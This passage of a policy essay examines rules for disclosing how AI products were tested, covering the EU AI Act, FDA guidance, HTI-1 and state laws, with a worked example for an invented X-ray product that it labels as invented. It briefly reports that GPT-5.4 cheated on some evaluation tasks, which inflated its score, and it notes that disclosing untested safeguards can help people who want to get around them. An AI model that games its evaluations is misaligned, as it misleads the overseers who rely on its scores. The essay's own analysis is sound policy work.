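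Disclosures also need comparable units. A restaurant score of 92 means roughly the same in two parts of Los Angeles if the inspectors are consistent. California's disengagement reports had a fixed format too, but their counts weren't comparable without the miles driven in each condition. For a vendor's test conditions, the natural units are the number and share of cases from each condition. A description such as "tested in diverse clinical environments" could satisfy a disclosure requirement without giving readers useful information.

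Disclosure also helps only when its readers can act on it. A diner can choose another restaurant, and a journal editor can refuse an unregistered trial, though, judging by the number of late registrations, editors often don't. A hospital can demand a local test before signing a contract. A patient typing symptoms into a chatbot has fewer options, and would probably benefit more from a regulator or journalist reading the statement than from reading it themselves.

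Finally, someone has to check that the information is true, and a statement of test conditions would be weakest on this point. The public can compare a register with an article, but only the vendor has the log showing which scanners produced its test images. Vendors can also make honest mistakes, as Anthropic did when it believed that its cybersecurity tests ran on a closed network. A checker would need access to the vendor's records and, for some conditions, to the test itself.

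| Case | Fixed format | Comparable units | Reader able to act | Check on accuracy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Yes | Mostly | Journal editors | Anyone can compare register and article | Fewer positive results, partly for other reasons |
| Publication of trial results | Yes | Mostly | Doctors and researchers | Officials know which results are due | 41% on time in 2019 |
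| Restaurant grades | Yes | Yes, if inspectors are consistent | Diners | Inspectors, some of them lenient | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
| HTI-1 | Yes | Partly | Hospitals | Difficult from outside | Hard to measure |
| Disengagement reports | Yes | No | Regulator, press and campaigners | Limited | Misleading comparisons between companies |

Five cases can't show which of the four features matters most, and restaurant grades nominally had all four without clearly making anyone healthier. The cases also suggest that a rule can improve what people report long before it improves the product. Registration made it harder to present a failed heart drug as a success, which helps doctors choose treatments, but it didn't make the drug work better. Likewise, a vendor that had to state its test conditions might go on selling a device that does badly on Canon scanners, but a hospital with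 those scanners would have a better chance of finding out before buying it.

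## Present law and the drafting of a disclosure rule

None of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States requires vendors to publish a full statement of test conditions. From December 2027, the EU will require vendors of some products to provide most of the information such a statement would contain, but the fullest version will go to regulators, not buyers. In the United States, device makers publish short summaries, and suppliers of health-record software give their customers somewhat more information. Three states have passed laws that cover the largest AI developers, but these laws are mostly about preventing catastrophes.

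### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Vendors of these systems must supply instructions to deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system. *Article 13*, as published online by the European Commission, requires the instructions to state the accuracy that the vendor has tested and that users can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that accuracy. *Article 15* also requires the vendor to declare which measures of accuracy it used.

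Under the Act, a vendor that knows its X-ray reader does badly on portable machines would have to warn the hospital, but wouldn't have to give the number of cases or a separate score for each machine. The vendor must give results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". It must also give information about the test data only "when appropriate", and can apparently give a specification of the inputs instead, because the Act joins the two with "or".

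It is also unclear how the Act treats a condition that nobody tested. A vendor that never tested its product on a portable machine doesn't know how well it works on one. But published evidence shows that results change between hospitals, so the vendor could hardly call a drop in performance unforeseeable.

The vendor must also compile a technical file for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. *Annex IV* requires the file to include the system's version, the main characteristics of the test data, accuracy for particular groups, and "test logs and all test reports", dated and signed. *Article 74* of the European Union's Act also gives authorities, but not hospitals, full access to the test data where their work requires it, so an inspector could count how many X-rays in the test came from portable machines.

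The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties would have applied from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the product. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

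Some products may remain exempt for much longer. A vendor that sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a chest X-ray reader in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for ten years without writing the new instructions. AI products seldom stay unchanged for that long, so the length of the exemption may depend largely on whether authorities treat a retrained model as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

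Device makers may get lighter duties too. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify which of the Act's requirements it will relax where existing product law protects people equally well. Articles 13 and 15 and the technical file could be among them. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law, which will incorporate the Act's requirements later.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their tests and results and give this documentation to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) or national authorities on request. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies" as well as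 the results.

Margoni and King (2026) call this a tiered system, in which different readers get different amounts of information. Companies that build on a model get enough technical detail to do so safely, according to Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The summary doesn't cover testing, so the public has to rely on what a developer volunteers about how it tested its chatbot.

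The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Office can demand documents, access models to run its own tests, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, though the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose other methods. Besides disclosure, the code sets standards for the tests themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes its requirement that signatories test models in ways that match "the model's expected use context". Signatories may have to adjust the tools, the software around the model and the amount of computing it can use.

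The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits this part of the code to models with systemic risk and excludes the products that companies build from them. The chapter concerns dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a signatory must make its test of hacking ability realistic but can still test medical advice with single, perfectly worded prompts.

### The United States

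The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that vendors describe their test data, report results for relevant groups of patients and include a model card in the public summary. Following these recommendations would fill many of the gaps that auditors found in those summaries. But FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final, and the binding rule still requires only "a brief discussion" of the tests.

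HTI-1, the federal rule on predictive tools in health records, requires vendors to give customers 31 items of information but does not require them to make that information public. HTI-5, a proposal to remove the requirement, has no effect unless officials adopt it as a final rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, the languages it supports, and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require developers to disclose how well a model performs its ordinary work, or under what conditions they tested it.

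New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

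| Rule | Test conditions | Test results | Who sees them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Partly | Yes, overall accuracy | Organisations that use the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Yes | Yes, with full reports | Authorities and notified bodies | The same dates |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | AI Office and national authorities, on request | In force |
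| FDA device summaries | Briefly | Partly | Everyone | In force |
| HTI-1 | Partly | Yes, unless unavailable | Customers | In force unless a final rule removes it |
| California SB 53 | No | Summary, for catastrophic risks only | Everyone | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly a safety framework | Mainly incident reports | Public for the framework, state for incidents | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly a safety framework | Annual audits from 2028 | Depends on the document | From January 2027 |

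### Voluntary reporting formats

Voluntary formats for language models are more exact about settings and uncertainty than these laws are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2. Nine countries and the EU built on it in a document for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* says evaluators should record the model's version, its reasoning effort, whether its safeguards were on and which company's servers ran it, and should state what the test leaves out.

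Two of the network's recommendations address the problem of choosing the best of many variants. Evaluators should keep a record of every setting they tried and discarded, and they should adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. The suggested split is 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score. A benchmark of 500 questions then leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score. With 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

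The network's document doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or studies with human users, and it leaves most of the problems specific to agentic tasks to other guides. Following it would have produced a thorough record of the test in which chatbots named a relevant medical condition 95% of the time, but that record would not have shown how much worse the chatbots' users would do.

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes adding a line for conflicts of interest. It also proposes confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

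BenchmarkCards, the form that Raman and colleagues propose, describe a test instead of a product, so one card can serve every vendor that uses the same test, which reduces the work. In the medical example, the designers state that each prompt contains all the necessary facts, and the buyer marks this as only partly true in use because patients forget things or get them wrong. But a card has no place for a product's version, settings or score.

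OpenAI recommends reporting how evaluators checked that a score was genuine. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. A reader who saw only the higher figure would have been misled, even with a complete list of settings.

Neither the network nor the Canadian proposals call for the number of cases and the score in each operating condition. The clinic in the earlier example needed those figures to work out its own error rate.

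### A minimum statement, filled in

A usable statement could fit on a page. The one below is for Larkfield CXR, a product from a German company. The product, the company and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Larkfield CXR |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Alerts a doctor to possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults in hospital |
| Conditions tested | 4,110 archived X-rays from two German hospitals, January to June 2025. The software refused to read 110. Of the rest, 400 showed a collapsed lung and 3,600 did not |
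| Results by condition | See the next table |
| Known uses not tested | Machines from makers other than the two in the test; patients with metal implants; what doctors do after an alert. Some customers use the product on patients aged 14 to 17, whom the test did not include |
| Version and settings | Version 2.3, alert threshold 0.40. The company compared six versions on other X-rays before choosing this one |
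| Who ran the test | Company staff. Three radiologists, paid by the company, decided which X-rays showed a collapsed lung |
| Changes since | Version 2.4 (September 2026) has new software for importing images. The company retested it on fixed machines only |

| Condition | Collapsed lungs in the test | Found | Share found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine, chest drain in place | 100 | 96 | 96% | 90–98% |
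| Fixed machine, no drain | 200 | 176 | 88% | 83–92% |
| Portable machine, chest drain in place | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80–95% |
| Portable machine, no drain | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| All | 400 | 354 | 88.5% | 85–91% |

The company should also report false alarms in the same way. For example, it might report that, among X-rays without a collapsed lung, the system wrongly flagged 5% of those from fixed machines and 10% of those from portable ones.

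An intensive care unit that takes most of its X-rays with portable machines and wants to catch untreated collapsed lungs would look at the fourth row, where the product misses 30% of cases, compared with 11.5% overall. The interval is wide because the company had only 40 such cases, which is a reason for the unit to run its own test before relying on the alerts.

The fourth row also shows that the choice of categories matters. If the company had reported results by machine and, separately, by whether there was a drain, the scores would have been 82% for portable machines and 85% for patients without a drain, and the 70% would not have appeared. But a rule can't demand every combination. Ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, so 400 collapsed lungs would leave most of them without a case. The rule's drafters have to name a few combinations for each kind of product,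 preferably with advice from its users.

Larkfield could probably comply with Article 13 by giving its overall accuracy of 88.5% and adding a sentence that warns of lower accuracy on portable machines. The intensive care unit would know to be careful but wouldn't know how much lower the accuracy would be.

A statement for a chatbot would have the same seven items but list different conditions, such as the language, the number of messages and who wrote the prompts. The settings would include the product the vendor tested through, the tools available and the reasoning effort. A vendor that changes its software every few weeks could keep the original dated statement and add each change to the last line, marking which results it has rechecked. The vendor would spend most of its effort deciding which changes matter.

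### Trade secrets

Developers worry that such statements would expose their methods and data, and Mondaq raises the same concern about Article 13. A competitor could copy little from the Larkfield statement, though the 70% figure might lose the company some sales. The names of the two hospitals, or how the company chose its alert threshold, could be more sensitive.

Vendors could protect their trade secrets by filing the details confidentially with authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces, requires authorities to protect the trade secrets they receive. An inspector could then check the details, but a hospital choosing a product would not see them.

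SB 53 offers a better compromise. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, so the hospital can at least see that something is missing. The developer must also keep the full version for five years.

Vendors may still claim trade secrecy too broadly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes such claims as an obstacle to enforcing the AI Act, even though Article 78 protects confidential information. A rule could prevent the worst abuses by listing a few items that vendors can never treat as secret, starting with the number of cases and the score in each condition. With that addition, the remedy seems adequate for most products.

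### Help to attackers

ISED Canada would withhold dangerous test data, details of how to get past a model's safeguards, and much of any question set that later models could learn from. It distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and both from the developer, who needs to know about a weakness to fix it. A vendor could publish how many attacks it tried and what share succeeded, and send the methods to a government institute.

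That works for conditions the vendor has tested, but less well for those it hasn't. For untested attacks, no available remedy protects both the buyer and the system. If a company discloses that it has never tested its safeguards in Tamil, the information helps a hospital in Chennai, but it equally helps someone trying to get around them. The company could report the gap confidentially and get a few months to test it before having to publish, but the hospital would be using the chatbot in the meantime without knowing about the gap.

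### Cost to small firms

If filling in the form takes €5,000 of staff time, that is 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns €500,000 and 0.001% for one that earns €500 million. The AI Act lets small and mid-sized companies submit the technical file on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This helps with the paperwork, provided the simplified form keeps the case counts.

New York exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. A revenue threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks, since few smaller companies can afford to train the most powerful models. It would work poorly for medical devices, because a small company's product can miss as many collapsed lungs per thousand patients as a large company's. A threshold based on how many patients a product affects would be fairer, though it would exempt a new product until it had reached enough patients.

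The larger expense is running new tests. A rule that lets vendors answer "not tested" avoids this expense but gives them a reason not to test, as the earlier example with three scores showed. Lawmakers could require and subsidise tests in two or three conditions, or hospitals could pool X-rays into a shared test set that every vendor may use. A rare condition would still be expensive to test under any form or threshold, because someone has to pay for the work of finding, say, the one patient in a thousand who has it.

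### Box-ticking

Companies can comply with a badly drafted rule by writing sentences that are true of any product. Requiring numbers prevents some of this. Drafters could also limit the answer for each named condition to "tested, with this result", "tested, result withheld" or "not tested". Buyers could then draw their own conclusions from a withheld result, which they can't do from the answer "not available" that HTI-1 permits.

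Vendors may game a fixed list of operating conditions. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming and recommends flexible templates. If the rule names portable machines, a vendor may improve its product's performance on those and neglect its performance on patients with implants. Regulators could revise the list every two years using reports of failures, but vendors would still know the current list in advance.

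Someone also has to check that the numbers are true. The audits in Illinois and the EU authorities' access to test data are the best models available, but audits deter dishonesty only if they are frequent enough or the penalty is large enough. If an auditor catches a false statement with probability $p$, the fine is $F$ and the vendor gains $G$ from the lie, then a vendor that cares only about money will be honest when

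$$pF > G$$

For small and mid-sized companies, the AI Act caps most fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. If authorities audit one statement in 20 and always spot a false one, the expected fine for a false statement is at most €15,000, and a single hospital contract could be worth far more. To deter false statements, the authorities would have to audit more often or rely on other consequences, such as the loss of the right to sell the product or lawsuits from injured patients.

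Even then, audits can't catch everything. An auditor who reads Larkfield's records can confirm that 100 of the 400 X-rays marked as showing a collapsed lung came from portable machines, but might not notice that the company's radiologists had missed collapsed lungs on other X-rays.

### Narrowing the stated use

A vendor that doesn't want to test on portable machines can write "for fixed machines only" in its instructions. This is honest and even desirable if hospitals follow the instructions, because it keeps the product away from patients it might fail. It becomes a problem when the vendor's sales staff keep offering the product to intensive care units.

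According to Springlex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*, a system's intended purpose under the AI Act includes the conditions of use in the vendor's "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as in its instructions. A brochure with a picture of a portable machine could therefore count against the vendor. Article 13 also requires warnings about risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Larkfield form goes slightly further by including a question about known uses that the company didn't test. In its answer, the company admits that some customers use its product on teenagers, even though the label says adults.

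General-purpose products are much harder to deal with. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the July amendments require the original vendor to help, including by sharing known limitations and how the system fails. But the European Union exempts a vendor that has clearly ruled out such a change, which takes only one sentence in the terms of use. A small company that builds a triage tool on the system anyway has no right to the documentation under this provision.

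A similar sentence can cover ordinary users. A chatbot's terms may say that it doesn't give medical advice even though many people ask it about their symptoms. A rule could ignore the terms and count any purpose that makes up more than, say, 1% of conversations as an intended use. For a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, that threshold would be 100,000 a day, too many for the company to plausibly call the use unforeseen.

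Such a rule would depend on the vendor to classify its users' conversations, and a vendor that expected new duties to follow might prefer not to. It often couldn't classify conversations in products that other companies build on its model, because it may not be allowed to read them. Until an adequate remedy exists, tests of how a general-purpose chatbot handles medical questions will have to come from the vendor voluntarily or from outsiders who ignore the disclaimer.
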